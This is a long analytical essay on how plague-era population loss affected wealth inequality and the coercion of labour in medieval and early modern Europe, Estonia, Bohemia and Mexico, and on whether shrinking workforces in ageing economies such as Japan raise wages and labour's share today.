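Between 1350 and 1450 the population of Esslingen fell from about 9,060 to 5,404, while Munich's rose slightly, yet wealth became more equal in both. Property could therefore spread without a lasting fall in a city's population. In Rostock, however, inequality rose. The city belonged to the Hansa, a league of trading towns that prospered after the plague, and it had as many inhabitants in 1400 as in 1300. Alfani and colleagues suggest that poor migrants replenished its population and widened the wealth gap between households. Their hypothesis fits what is known about migration to the Baltic ports.

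The levelling also lasted longer in some places than in others. In Tuscany inequality was rising again by the 1370s or 1380s. In Prato the index reached 0.743 in 1402, above its level before the plague, but later fell back. In Impruneta the index also rose from the late fourteenth century, but did not return to its old level until the eighteenth. In Piedmont, in north-western Italy, and in many German cities, wealth inequality kept falling until about 1450.

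Historians have inferred that wealth inequality fell in England after the Black Death, but they have not observed the fall directly. A provisional study finds that wealth was more concentrated in 1524–25 than in 1327–32. English wages and other indicators moved much as they did on the continent, where wealth inequality fell, so the study infers that English inequality probably fell after the plague and then rose past its old level. The English tax lists omit everyone below a minimum wealth, so researchers have to assume how wealth was distributed among the people left out. For London in 1327–32, including them in this way raises the inequality index from 0.664 to 0.953. The timing and size of any fall in English inequality are therefore unknown.

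### Why the plague of 1629–30 did not level northern Italy

By the seventeenth century, rich Italian families had learned to protect their estates from plague through entail (in Italy, the *fideicommissum*), a legal device that keeps family property undivided across generations. Tuscan families rarely used it before the Black Death, but it was common by the second half of the fifteenth century, according to Alfani's 2024 survey. The law still provided for estates to be divided among heirs, but most of a large fortune could now pass intact to the next generation.

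When the plague of 1629–30 killed about a third of northern Italy's people, much less property came up for sale than after 1348. Labourers' wages did not rise, so they had no more money than before to buy it with. Merchants' investment in land concentrated ownership further.

Alfani compares five infected cities with Cherasco, a Piedmontese city that escaped the epidemic, and finds no apparent difference in how their wealth inequality developed between about 1600 and 1650. The deadliest outbreaks did not reduce inequality the most either. The plague killed 38% of people in Bergamo, 59% in Padua and 62% in Verona, but only Bergamo's inequality index fell, from 0.723 in 1610 to 0.715 in 1640, and by 1700 it had risen to 0.764. Cherasco is a weak control, because it is a single city and the court of Savoy took refuge there during the plague, which could have affected who owned property.

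A historian could easily miss a brief fall in inequality when the registers are decades apart. Ivrea, also in Piedmont, kept books of corrections to its registers, and some of these survive, so Alfani could follow the distribution closely from 1620 to 1649. The index fell during the epidemic, but by 1632 it had risen above its earlier level. Similar short falls may have happened elsewhere without appearing in the records.

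Entail can explain why the largest estates did not break up, but it does not easily explain why a fall in inequality was reversed within two years, as in Ivrea. Poor migrants who moved into the houses of the dead could have raised inequality again that quickly, and Alfani mentions migration as one way for inequality to rebound. Entail also cannot be the main reason inequality rose again in Tuscany in the 1370s, when entail was not yet common. Because wages were flat at a time when entail had spread, we cannot tell from the Italian evidence which mattered more. Separating their effects would require comparing otherwise similar places where families did and did not use entail.

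### Germany, where plague came with war

Germany suffered the same wave of plague in 1627–29, during the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48, and wealth did become more equal there. Germany's Gini index of wealth was just under 0.68 around 1600, 0.62 by 1650 and 0.59 by 1700, while the Italian average was about 0.80. In Augsburg, one of the richest cities, the index fell from 0.843 in 1604 to 0.751 in 1660. In Schwäbisch Hall it fell from 0.757 in 1618 to 0.607 in 1652.

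To separate the effects of the war from those of the plague, Alfani, Gierok and Schaff compared Germany with the Sabaudian State, the lands of the dukes of Savoy around Piedmont. These lands also belonged to the Holy Roman Empire and had a similar plague, but had little fighting. Wealth inequality did not fall there, as it should have if plague alone had reduced it in Germany. Alfani concludes that the war caused most of the German decline in inequality.

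But the war could have reduced inequality in several ways. Armies destroyed buildings and other capital, which hurt the rich most because they owned most of it. Catholic and Protestant rulers took property from wealthy opponents and gave it to wealthy supporters, which may have reduced some of the largest fortunes. The war also made workers scarce because, together with the plague, it killed 40% of Germany's people, according to the historians' summary on VoxEU. Afterwards land was cheap and wages were higher, and small landholders gained most, much as they had after the Black Death. So the comparison with Savoy shows that the war mattered, but not how much of its effect came from destroyed property and how much from population loss.

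Alfani, Gierok and Schaff, in *Poverty in Germany from the Black Death until the beginning of industrialization*, find that poverty declined after the war, as it had after the Black Death, so greater equality did not simply mean that everyone was poor. At least some of the survivors at the bottom were better off, or the poorest had died in greater numbers.

### Taxes and the return of inequality

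From about 1450, wealth became steadily more concentrated in most of the parts of Europe historians have studied, including places where the economy was stagnant. One possible reason is regressive taxation, which takes a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich. This lets rich families save more and buy land when poor families have to sell.

The Republic of Venice is the best-studied case. Its tax system favoured nobles over commoners and townspeople over peasants. Around 1550–70, the state took the equivalent of 6.2 days of a building labourer's wages per person each year, compared with 4.7 in the Dutch Republic and 2.8 in England. The burden had risen by 16% by the eve of the 1630 plague, and it rose by another 46% between the 1620s and 1760–80. Most of the money went on war and debts from earlier wars, and almost none on the poor.

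Alfani, Di Tullio and Fochesato (2020), in *The determinants of wealth inequality in the Republic of Venice (1400-1800)*, tested whether population, economic growth or taxes explained rising inequality. They used 108 observations from 28 communities or groups of communities on the Venetian mainland. When they compared each community with itself over time, only taxation had a statistically significant effect. A 10% increase in tax per head went with a rise of about 0.026 in the Gini index. In the version published in 2025, Alfani and colleagues again conclude that regressive taxation had a relatively strong effect.

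The result is less secure than one would expect from the number of observations, because the tax figure in any year is the same for every community. The estimate therefore depends on a small number of dates, about fifty years apart, and anything else that changed across the whole Venetian mainland at those dates could be mistaken for an effect of taxes. When the period is split, higher taxes went with more inequality before 1630 but with less afterwards. The three historians regard the later result as a distortion caused by the plague. It disappears when they leave out the first decades after the epidemic, but taxes still have no significant effect after 1630. The Venetian evidence therefore better supports the claim that taxes increased inequality before the plague than the claim that they kept the plague from reversing the increase.

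The plague did have some effect on local differences in inequality. After 1630, more densely populated communities were more unequal, which was not clearly true before. One explanation is that the places that lost the most people were left with fewer inhabitants per square kilometre and more property to redistribute. But there are no death rates for the rural communities to test this, and the figures for Bergamo, Padua and Verona suggest the opposite.

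### Does only catastrophe level?

Scheidel argues that violent shocks are necessary for any large fall in inequality. In his view, the rich normally control the state and its use of force, which lets them defend and enlarge their property. Only a shock as large as a world war, the collapse of an empire or a great pandemic breaks that control or destroys enough wealth to reduce inequality greatly. The Black Death is one of his main examples.

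Alfani agrees with Scheidel that catastrophes can reduce inequality and that the Black Death did, but he objects that Scheidel does not explain why so few other epidemics had the same effect. The plagues of the seventeenth century were almost as deadly in parts of Italy, yet wealth there kept concentrating. Alfani argues that because a plague leaves land and buildings intact, laws and customs decide who ends up with them. The Thirty Years' War is the only preindustrial war known to have caused a large and lasting fall in inequality. Other wars tended to increase it because they led to higher regressive taxes.

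These objections leave much of Scheidel's thesis intact. He claims only that levelling requires catastrophe, so the Italian plagues, which show that mass death is not sufficient, do not contradict him. A counterexample would have to be a case of levelling in peacetime. Alfani points to the decades after 1945, when redistributive taxes and welfare states further reduced inequality in the West. However, many of those taxes had grown out of the world wars, so the case could support either view. In Schwäbisch Hall, townsmen gradually took over the city council and the salt trade from the nobility, and the town's inequality index fell from 0.790 in 1396 to 0.735 in 1545. That looks like levelling through politics, but the fall was small and began in the long aftermath of the Black Death.

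Alfani's point is the more useful one for predicting what scarce labour will do. The number of deaths alone is not enough to predict who will own the property left behind. His explanation of what decides this is less well established, because the evidence for entail rests mostly on timing and the evidence for taxes comes largely from one state.

### Equality in property but not in power

A falling Gini index can also mean either that the poor grew richer or that everyone grew poorer, as the historian Samuel Cohn points out in *Paradoxes of Inequality in Renaissance Italy*. In Prato the index fell from 0.683 in 1428 to 0.624 in 1487 and 0.575 in 1546. Cohn thinks much of this later equality came from the town's ruin, although the fall looks like a long continuation of the levelling after the Black Death. As early as 1393–94, an average family in one of Prato's quarters had only 17% more wealth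 than one in the nearby mountain community of Morello. Florence dominated the town, and in 1512 soldiers sacked it and killed many of its people.

He accepts that ordinary people prospered in much of Italy during the century after the plague. He mainly argues that elites responded by widening the political and cultural distance between themselves and everyone else. Artisans' guilds lost power, and fewer artisans sat in the larger legislative assemblies. In Tuscany and Umbria, peasants, artisans and shopkeepers had once paid for works of art in churches so that God and their neighbours would remember them. These families had more money by the end of the fourteenth century, but their commissions were becoming rare because the minimum price of a commission had risen sharply.

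Cohn presents this partly as a hypothesis for further research. Guilds could have lost power for reasons unrelated to the plague, such as the growth of larger states, and the evidence on art comes from only two regions. But his argument suggests one reason the spread of property did not last. The artisans and peasants who had gained property were losing their say in politics, which shaped inheritance law and taxation.

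## When scarce workers gain power and when they are coerced

### Two outcomes from one shortage

Plague survivors' earnings depended on more than markets. Many medieval peasants were serfs, who had to work for a lord for part of the week in return for the land they farmed and usually needed the lord's permission to leave. These duties faded in most of western Europe after the Black Death, but lords in much of eastern Europe later increased them, a change historians call the second serfdom.

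*Was Domar Right?* (Klein and Ogilvie, 2017) summarises the main explanations. The economic historian Michael Postan argued that scarce labour frees workers. In twelfth- and thirteenth-century England, a growing population left peasants with few alternatives, so lords could demand more labour from them. After the plague, peasants could move to vacant farms or urban workshops, so lords had to demand less. Douglass North and Robert Paul Thomas applied the same reasoning to western Europe as a whole.

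The economist Evsey Domar argued the opposite in 1970. Where land is plentiful and workers are few, free workers are expensive, so landowners there have the most to gain from forcing people to work. He pointed to slavery in thinly populated parts of the Americas and to seventeenth-century Russia, where serfdom tightened after conquest had added land faster than people.

The historian Robert Brenner rejected both arguments in 1976. He reasoned that the same labour shortage preceded freedom in some countries and bondage in others, so it could not explain either outcome. In his view, the result depended on who won the struggle between peasants and lords.

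Postan and Domar may both have been right about part of the process, because scarcity makes a worker worth more both to the lord who controls him and to everyone else who might hire him. The timing suggests that in some places the Black Death was at most a distant cause of the second serfdom. In Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, most scholars date its start to around 1500, and it intensified after the Thirty Years' War.

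### How force changes the bargain

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, combine the two effects in one model. A lord first decides how much to spend on force, which includes friendly courts and people who catch runaways as well as armed guards. He then offers a worker a contract with a wage if the harvest is good and perhaps a punishment if it fails. The worker can refuse and leave, but is harmed if he does.

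Let u be the value of the worker's outside option, meaning the best alternative to the present employer or lord, and let g be the harm the lord inflicts by force on a worker who refuses his offer. Refusing is worth u − g, so the lord doesn't need to offer more than that.

The lord sees the harvest but not the worker's effort, so he encourages effort by paying for good harvests. Each extra unit of force lets him cut that payment by one unit. When the worker tries harder, good harvests are more frequent, so the lord saves this money more often. Force is therefore most profitable when the lord wants a lot of effort.

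In the model, lords use less force on workers with good alternatives, even though those workers are harder to keep. A better alternative makes a worker's effort more expensive, so the lord settles for less of it, and force then saves him less money. Workers therefore gain from both the better alternative itself and the reduction in force. A higher price for the harvest leads lords to use more force, because it makes effort, and therefore force, more valuable to them.

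Suppose a good harvest is worth V and a failed one nothing, and let a be the chance of a good harvest, which depends on effort. In a simple version of the model, the lord's profit is

a(V − u + g) − 70a² − g²/80.

Here 70a² is the extra pay needed to obtain effort, and g²/80 is the cost of force. Profit is highest when a = (V − u)/100 and g = 40a.

Before a plague, V is 120 and u is 40. Afterwards, fewer workers produce less grain, so its price rises and V increases to 132. In an isolated village, u rises only to 42 because workers have almost nowhere else to go. In a village near a free town that is short of workers, u rises to 62.

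| | Value of good harvest (V) | Outside option (u) | Chance of good harvest (a) | Wage after good harvest | Force (g) | Worker's welfare (u − g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 120 | 40 | 80% | 64 | 32 | 8 |
| After, isolated village | 132 | 42 | 90% | 69 | 36 | 6 |
| After, near a town | 132 | 62 | 70% | 83 | 28 | 34 |

In the model, a shortage of workers increases coercion only if it raises the value of output by more than it raises workers' outside options. In the isolated village, the shortage raises the value of output by 12 and the outside option by only 2, so coercion increases. Near the town, the outside option rises by 22, so coercion falls.

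Wages rise in both villages, but the isolated workers are worse off than before because they have to work harder and face a harsher punishment when the harvest fails. A historian with only the wage records would wrongly conclude that these workers had gained.

A serf's outside option also depends on what other lords do, because in the model a runaway may end up with another coercive lord instead of reaching freedom. If the chance of this is 20%, the outside option falls by a quarter of the force that lords typically use. If it is 50%, the outside option falls by the full amount. A lord who builds up his guard therefore also makes it easier for his neighbours to hold their serfs.

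Acemoglu and Wolitzky think the model can explain the division of Europe. The east had fewer and weaker towns, so population decline improved serfs' outside options less there. Western Europe was also buying large amounts of eastern grain, which raised the value of serfs' work. But the model is compatible with Brenner's argument. It takes the cost of force as given, and that cost depends on whether the law allows serfdom and whose side the courts take. It also assumes that each lord starts out with workers and does not have to compete with other lords to attract them, which itself results from lords' political power.

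### Forced labour in Estonia and Bohemia

Estonia provides the most direct test of whether scarcity can increase coercion. A small German-speaking elite, the Baltic Germans, dominated the country under Swedish and then Russian rule, and the great majority of Estonians were serfs. *Contagious Coercion* (Raster, 2023) compares manors after three plagues between 1601 and 1712, using thousands of records of what serf households owed their lords.

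The last of these plagues came in 1710–12 and reduced the population from about 400,000 to 170,000. Some manors lost nobody and others lost every serf. Raster finds that, within a county, soil, roads, population density and earlier labour duties do not predict which manors suffered most. Comparing manors within a county is therefore close to an experiment in which chance decides where workers become scarce.

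Raster measures coercion as the days of labour a lord demanded each week per *haken*, a unit of about six hectares. In 1732 the average was 27 days. A typical household had half a *haken* or less, so it could owe up to 14 days a week, which it could meet only by sending several people.

Manors that lost more people demanded more labour after all three plagues, but the effect was large only after the last one. Raster's formula measures population loss by dividing the number of people lost by the number remaining. By that measure, a manor that lost half its people in 1710–12 demanded 4.3 more days per *haken* than one that lost nobody, or about 16% of the average. The estimate rises to 9.4 days when Raster uses recorded plague deaths to isolate the population loss caused by the plague, but this figure is very imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from half a day to 18 days.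 If the published figures use the more common definition, which divides by the original population, both estimates for such a manor would be half as large.

The main alternative explanation for this result is the war that brought the plague. In the same years, Russia took Estonia from Sweden and gave the Baltic Germans back the many estates the Swedish crown had confiscated. These events could explain why lords demanded more labour across the whole country, but they could explain the differences between neighbouring manors only if the manors that changed hands, or that armies damaged most, also tended to lose the most people.

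The estimates do not show directly how many more days each survivor worked, because days per *haken* also rise if a lord gives serfs less land for the same work, and peasants did farm less land on the worst-hit manors. Raster does show that serfs owed more labour for the same amount of land, when a free market with so much empty land should have reduced what they owed.

The evidence from Bohemia is similar. Klein and Ogilvie used a 1757 tax register that records forced labour in 11,349 villages. The average village had about 13 households and owed its lord 27 days of human labour a week, or two days per household. They adjusted for the characteristics of each estate to allow for differences between lords and their administrations. In three-quarters of the villages, 10% more land per household went with 2 to 3.4% more forced labour. Many serfs also had to bring draft animals. With the animals'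 work included, the increase is 5 to 10% in nine-tenths of the villages.

The relationship disappeared only where land was extremely plentiful, at more than about 30 hectares per household. Serfs there needed most of their time to feed themselves, so lords could not extract much more from them. Bohemian lords were similarly lenient in villages that the Thirty Years' War had almost emptied.

Klein and Ogilvie argue that forced labour did not itself determine how much land each household had. Medieval charters had fixed the size of farms, and serfs could not leave without permission. A more serious problem is that forced labour was also a kind of rent, so a household with a large farm may have owed more days because it had more land, whether or not workers were scarce. Raster's estimates avoid this problem because they measure labour per unit of land. The Bohemian figures also cover only a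 single year, so they cannot show what happened when a village lost people.

Nearby towns made no clear difference to forced labour in Bohemia. Klein and Ogilvie conclude that the towns were too weak to give serfs a real alternative. Many stood on lords' estates, where the townspeople were themselves subject to a form of serfdom. This is consistent with Acemoglu and Wolitzky's explanation of the second serfdom, but it does not test whether strong towns reduce coercion. That would require comparing villages near free towns with similar villages far from them.

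### Did the Black Death free German peasants?

Gingerich and Vogler (2020), in *Pandemics and Political Development*, argue that whether scarce workers gain power or are coerced depends on how much of the population is lost. Lords can hold down wages only if they agree not to hire each other's workers. After a small loss, a lord gains little by breaking the agreement. After a large loss, a lord without workers may have to leave his crop in the field, so he will offer better terms to other lords' peasants and the agreement collapses.

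The plague hit much of western and south-western Germany hard, while many towns further east largely escaped. Gingerich and Vogler scored each area by adding up the death rates in recorded outbreaks, giving nearby outbreaks more weight. They compared these scores with landownership and voting more than five centuries later. The table shows the estimated difference for an area whose score was one standard deviation higher, which is a typical gap between areas. The ranges cover estimates that give different weights to distant outbreaks, with and without adjustment for other differences between areas.

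| Outcome | Difference with a higher plague score |
|---|---|
| Gini index of landholding, late 19th century | 0.042 to 0.061 lower |
| Conservative Party vote, 1871 | 10.6 to 14.1 points lower |
| Nazi vote, 1930 | 1.7 to 2.8 points lower |
| Nazi vote, July 1932 | 3.4 to 8.8 points lower |

The Conservative Party of 1871 defended the privileges of large landowners, who could put pressure on their workers at elections. In Gingerich and Vogler's account, serfdom ended early where the plague had been severe, land ownership became more equal, people gained experience of local self-government, and their descendants were less willing to vote as landowners told them. Records show some of these steps. Between 1300 and 1500, towns in badly hit areas were more likely to begin electing mayors or councils, although this result is weaker after adjusting for other differences between towns. In early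 nineteenth-century Prussia, badly hit areas had fewer large estates and fewer farm servants.

The main concern is that eastern Germany differed from the west in many ways besides the plague. It had fewer towns, and its large estates grew grain for export. The score could partly reflect the number of towns, because an area with more towns has more places where someone could have recorded an outbreak. Gingerich and Vogler acknowledge gaps in the records. They adjust for the density of towns in 1300 and for distance to ports, rivers and trading cities, and they obtain similar results with other lists of outbreaks. These checks help, but they may not account for every earlier difference between east and west.

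The link with the Nazi vote is the least secure. The main estimates for 1930 and 1932 do not adjust for religion, even though Catholics were much less likely than Protestants to vote for the Nazis. The results for land are more plausible, since estates can stay in the same hands for centuries.

Estonia also counts against the idea that a large enough loss of population breaks the lords' agreement. The plague of 1710–12 killed a larger share of the population there than the Black Death did in most of Europe, yet lords demanded more labour, and the increase was greatest where deaths were highest. Baltic German lords controlled access to the towns and helped each other recover runaways. Their agreement held, so whether such an agreement lasts cannot depend only on the number of deaths.

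### Laws to hold down wages

English landowners had fewer ways to stop workers from leaving, but they could use the law to try to limit wages. The Ordinance of Labourers of 1349 required able-bodied people under sixty with no other means of support to accept work at the wages customary before the plague. The Statute of Labourers, which Parliament passed in 1351, set maximum rates for particular jobs. France passed a similar law that allowed slightly higher wages.

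Haddock and Kiesling (2002), in *The Black Death and Property Rights*, report that the authorities fined or imprisoned some labourers for accepting, or merely requesting, more than the legal maximum wage. A few workers died resisting the laws. The authorities apparently punished few of the employers who paid illegal wages.

Historians disagree about how well the laws worked at first. According to Conversable Economist, the English law held down money wages through most of the 1350s. That is hard to reconcile with an estimate, cited by Gingerich and Vogler, that the real wages of English farm workers rose by half immediately after the plague. The laws did not keep wages down for long. Governments kept changing the details, and by the early fifteenth century, after several more outbreaks of plague, English real wages were about 50% above their level before the Black Death.

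A maximum wage is hard to enforce when workers are very scarce. A landowner who needs reapers this week gains by paying more than the law allows, especially if his neighbours obey it. The reapers gain too, so neither side has a reason to report the deal. A ban on serfs leaving is easier to enforce, because the lord who loses a worker notices at once and wants him back.

Italian governments also issued decrees against labourers after the plague, but soon repealed them. Controls may have been especially hard to maintain in a region of small states, where workers could escape one government's rules by walking into another's territory.

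Haddock and Kiesling argue that the higher value of labour itself undermined serfdom, because workers had more to gain by claiming the right to their own labour. This is convincing for England but incomplete as a general explanation. The same increase also gave lords more reason to keep their serfs, and in Estonia they succeeded. The English laws show that landowners there also wanted to keep control of workers' labour.

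### Coercion and land in colonial Mexico

Sixteenth-century Mexico lost a larger share of its people than Europe did in the Black Death. Epidemics that arrived with the Spanish killed most of the indigenous population, yet real wages stagnated for much of the century. Coercion is a likely reason. The Spanish crown granted settlers the right to labour and tribute from indigenous communities under the *encomienda* system, and forced labour was also important in mining. However, conquest and disease also disrupted production, which could have held wages down even without coercion.

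Mexico also shows that coercion can begin when workers are plentiful and continue after they become scarce. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, whom Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite, found that European colonisers were more likely to set up coercive systems in densely populated places. One explanation is that guards, officials and courts cost much the same whether they control a hundred workers or a thousand, so colonisers had more to gain from them where there were many people. Mexico was densely settled when the Spanish took it over. By the time most of its people had died, the Spanish already had the means to coerce the survivors.

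Population loss also affected landownership differently in Mexico than in Germany. Emily Sellars and Jennifer Alix-Garcia found that in 1900 large estates were more prominent in the parts of Mexico where the population had collapsed. Gingerich and Vogler attribute the difference between the two countries to who owned the land beforehand. German lords already held most of it, so the plague mainly gave peasants more bargaining power. In Mexico, indigenous communities had held much of the land, and others could take it after so many of their members died. When labour became scarce, survivors could therefore lose their property as well as fail to gain higher wages.

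### What turns scarcity into power

Workers can use scarcity to bargain only if they can leave, as Estonia shows. When serfdom ended there in 1816–19, lords could still demand labour as rent for land, but peasants could legally move within the country. Raster finds that those who moved went to manors that demanded, on average, 2.3 fewer days of labour per *haken* each week. Peasants had wanted easier terms under serfdom too, but the law had kept them from moving to the manors that offered them.

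The right to leave was not enough to make Estonian peasants prosperous. Lords evicted many of them, few could afford to buy land, and historians generally think living standards fell in the decades after serfdom ended. The same families still owned most of the land, so a peasant who left one lord usually had to deal with another.

Workers therefore also need employers who compete for them. This competition depends less on the number of employers than on whether they can stop one another from offering more. Bohemia had more than a thousand estates, but the state prohibited lords from attracting each other's serfs with lighter duties. In England, by contrast, landowners who were short of workers kept paying more than the legal maximum wage.

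Whether scarce workers gain power or are coerced usually depends on the state, although not always on what its rulers want. The Swedish crown disliked serfdom, which did not exist in Sweden, and considered abolishing it in Estonia. The Baltic Germans successfully resisted because they ran the local administration and lords judged their own serfs.

Courts can also help employers in an economy where most workers are legally free. In nineteenth-century Britain, workers could choose among many employers, but under the Master and Servant Acts they could go to prison for leaving a job before their contract ended. Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman studied what happened when demand for labour rose. Acemoglu and Wolitzky read their evidence as consistent with Domar's argument that employers rely more on coercion when workers become more valuable.

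## Wages and the labour share in today's ageing economies

### Goodhart and Pradhan's argument

For most of the past half-century, employers in rich countries could draw on far more labour than before, the opposite of the shortage that followed the Black Death. Goodhart and Pradhan (2020), in *The Great Demographic Reversal*, estimate that the working-age population available to a Western manufacturer willing to move production rose from just over 700 million in 1980 to more than 2 billion by 2010. China and eastern Europe had joined the world trading system, and many Chinese villagers had moved to factories on the coast. In the West, the large postwar generations were of working age and had fewer children to support.

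Goodhart and Pradhan argue that this weakened Western workers. Firms moved factories to places with cheap labour, unions lost members, and people with little education ended up in service jobs with little bargaining power. Their pay stagnated, while the pay of managers and skilled workers, who faced less competition from the new workforce, rose sharply. Inequality therefore grew within most rich countries, even as the gap between Asian and Western wages narrowed.

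The working-age population is now shrinking in China and much of the West. Goodhart and Pradhan expect that employers who can no longer find cheap workers abroad will have to pay more at home. According to VoxEU's summary of their book, real wages and the labour share should both rise, although firms might replace workers with robots and AI instead. Inequality within countries should fall, helped by higher taxes on the rich.

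Goodhart and Pradhan also expect firms to respond to scarce labour by investing more, which would raise output per hour as well as pay. Wages could therefore rise as they predict without the labour share rising, if output per hour grew at least as fast as pay.

Their most successful forecast was about inflation. In summer 2020 they predicted that it would probably exceed 5% in 2021 and might approach 10%, while the European Central Bank expected about 1% in the following years. American consumer prices rose by about 7% in 2021. But as Gaspar (2021), in *Book Review*, makes clear, the forecast rested largely on the end of lockdowns and on what governments and central banks had spent, so its success is weak evidence about how ageing affects inflation. Gaspar names Japan as the obvious counterexample to the book, because its labour force had been declining since 1995 while inflation averaged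 about zero.

### Fewer workers and flat wages in Japan

Japan's working-age population peaked at 87.3 million in 1995 and has since fallen by 16%, according to the OECD. Yet from the mid-1990s until 2022, base pay for regular full-time employees never rose or fell by more than 1% in a year, Bank of Japan governor Kazuo Ueda said in his speech *Japan's Labor Market under Demographic Decline* (2025). In *Reasons for the Long-term Stagnation of Wages in Japan*, Makino calculates that real hourly pay across the whole economy, including employers' social insurance contributions, rose by a total of 1.2% between 2010 and 2018.

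Economists disagree about what happened to Japan's labour share. Makino finds that it fell in the 1980s and has been roughly stable since the 1990s, and puts it at 58.4% in 2018. Fukao, Ito and Perugini, in *A Microeconomic Analysis of the Declining Labor Share in Japan*, describe a significant decline over three decades and an unprecedented increase in economic inequality. The findings may differ because Makino covers the whole economy and counts part of self-employed people's income as pay, whereas Fukao and colleagues study individual firms.

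More recent company figures also show no rise in labour's share. In JILPT's *Business Operation and Labor's Share*, a statistical series from a Japanese labour research institute, workers received 71.6% of companies' value added in fiscal 2019 and 69.1% in fiscal 2023. The share jumped to 75.4% in the pandemic year of 2020, when sales fell. Using a different measure, which appears to cover large companies, the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute (2026) puts labour's share below 50% and finds that dividends now account for more than a fifth of value added.

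### Why wages in Japan stayed flat for so long

Goodhart and Pradhan reply that Japan aged while the rest of Asia had plenty of workers. Japanese companies moved production abroad, and workers in Japan moved into services, where they had little bargaining power. Makino's figures for manufacturing fit this account. The labour share there fell from 62.4% in 2000 to 52.9% in 2018, and real hourly pay fell by 1.2% between 2010 and 2018. But in the rest of the private economy, which includes most of the services where workers were supposedly weakest, hourly pay rose by 6.9% over the same eight years. Makino gives another reason for the manufacturing workers' losses. When the yen weakened after 2012, exporters recovered, but shareholders and managers took the gains.

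Goodhart and Pradhan also argue that Japanese productivity grew unusually fast. They put growth in output per worker at 2% a year, based on a 1% annual fall in the working-age population and a 1% rise in output per head. Such growth would help explain why prices did not rise, but it would make the flat wages harder to explain. But their calculation divides output by the number of people of working age, not the number at work. If the number at work stays constant, the same figures imply growth of only about 1%. Makino finds that growth in output per hour worked almost stopped after 2000 and slowed further after 2010.

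The number of people at work held up because many more women and older people took jobs. To offset a 16% fall in the working-age population, its employment rate would have to rise from, for example, 70% to 83%. Ueda reports that labour force participation among women aged 15 to 64 rose from about 60% in the early 2000s to 78% in 2025, and that it is above 25% among people aged 65 and over. Since the early 2010s, these extra workers have more than made up for the shrinking population. They also tended to take lower-paid jobs. Only about half of employed women have regular positions, compared with 80% of men, and firms often rehire retired employees at low wages.

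On this account, labour in Japan became scarce much later than the population figures suggest. Ueda thinks labour-force participation has limited room to rise further, since Japanese women are already about as likely to be in the labour force as women in northern Europe. A society can bring its non-working adults into work only once, so wages could start rising when there are few left to hire, even if they had been flat for decades.

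Other economists put more weight on weak demand and how firms set pay. After Japan's property and stock market bubble burst in the early 1990s, the economy stagnated, and firms had little need for more staff. According to Ueda, firms also came to assume that competitors would not raise prices, so they held down their own prices and wages even when costs rose. Makino blames a lack of investment. Between 2010 and 2018, capital per hour worked hardly grew, which had not happened over any comparable period since the war.

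Workers' bargaining position also weakened for reasons unrelated to population. Fukao and Perugini used data on Japanese industries from 1970 to 2012 in *Labour Market Institutions, Technology and Rent Sharing*, and found that the decline of unions and of regular employment made it harder for regular workers to get a share of their employers' profits. Bank of Japan economists Ikeda, Kawano and colleagues add in *Effects of Demographic Change on Labor Market and Wage Developments* (2025) that Japanese workers seldom changed employers. Firms that were short of staff could therefore keep their existing workers without paying them more, which medieval lords had needed laws and guards to do.

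Several of these explanations are probably correct, but they are hard to separate because they all applied at the same time. Japan's late wage growth fits the idea of a hidden reserve of workers. But it also coincided with the worldwide inflation after the pandemic, and Ueda believes Japan needed a large outside shock to change how its firms set pay.

### Japanese pay since inflation returned

Japanese unions and employers negotiate pay each spring in a round called *shunto*. The table shows the average increase won by unions in Rengo, the largest union confederation. These figures were published by the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. The changes in real wages come from Jiji Press' *Japan Real Wages Down 0.5 Pct in FY 2025* (2026) and Xinhua's *Japan's real wages rise 2.2 pct in September* (2026).

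| Year | Agreed pay increase | Change in average real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.07% | fell |
| 2023 | 3.58% | fell |
| 2024 | 5.10% | −0.5% |
| 2025 | 5.25% | −0.5% |
| 2026 | 5.01% | +2.2% (September, on a year earlier) |

The figures for 2022 to 2025 are for fiscal years, which end the following March. Real wages fell in all four years because prices rose faster than pay. They started rising in January 2026 and rose every month through September.

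Japanese pay is growing more slowly than the agreed increases suggest. Rengo represents only about a tenth of the workforce, and base pay accounted for 3.5 percentage points of the 5.01% agreed in 2026, according to Dong (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Much of the rest is the customary yearly increase for seniority. This raises each employee's pay but does little for average pay, because well-paid older employees retire and lower-paid beginners replace them. In fiscal 2025 unions won increases of 5.25%, but average pay rose by only 2.5% before adjusting for inflation.

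Some of the recent wage growth looks like an effect of labour scarcity. Among large Japanese companies, pay rose by 5.37% on average in 2026, but by 6.76% in construction, which has a chronic shortage of workers, and by 8.28% in information and communications, where firms compete for digital skills (Japan Today, *Major Japanese firms agree to raise wages by over 5%*, 2026). Ikeda and colleagues find that more people are changing jobs and that higher pay for part-time workers has begun to push up full-time pay.

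Real wages also grew because inflation slowed from 3.4% in September 2025 to 2.4% a year later, partly because of government subsidies. Real wages have now grown for nine months, but they fell for four years before that and are probably still below their 2021 level. Rengo intends to ask for wage rises of about 6% in 2027, according to *Rengo to Seek Wage Hikes of around 6 Pct in 2027 Shunto* (2026). Analysts expect large companies to report record profits for a sixth consecutive year, so the labour share may not be rising even now.

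### Italy, Germany and South Korea

Italy has the next-oldest population of the countries compared earlier, and its average real wage is lower than in 1990. In Germany, real wages fell by about 4% in 2022, when energy prices surged, and regained most of the loss over the next two years. Income inequality in both countries has changed little since the mid-2000s. Neither country shows the levelling that Goodhart and Pradhan expect, although German workers only recently began to retire in large numbers.

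South Korea is at a much earlier stage. Its working-age population started to shrink only around 2020, and people over 65 are even more likely to work there than in Japan. Inequality in incomes after taxes and benefits had been falling for most of the previous decade, while the workforce was still growing, so scarce labour cannot have been the main reason for the fall.

### Workers elsewhere, migrants and weak demand

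If Japanese firms avoided a labour shortage by moving production to China, today's firms might do the same in India and Africa, where the number of working-age people is still growing. Goodhart and Pradhan accept that this would weaken their forecast, but they doubt that governments there are capable enough for the two regions to take over China's role. Much of their case depends on this judgement. China combined a vast workforce with decent schooling and a state intent on growth, and no African country offers all three on a similar scale. But even a smaller boom in India and Africa could slow wage growth elsewhere.

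Employers can also recruit workers from abroad. Foreigners make up only about 3% of Japan's labour force, but they accounted for more than half of its growth between 2023 and 2024. Immigration can affect wages by filling the jobs in which shortages would otherwise have raised pay the most, even if it does not restore the old ratio of workers to pensioners.

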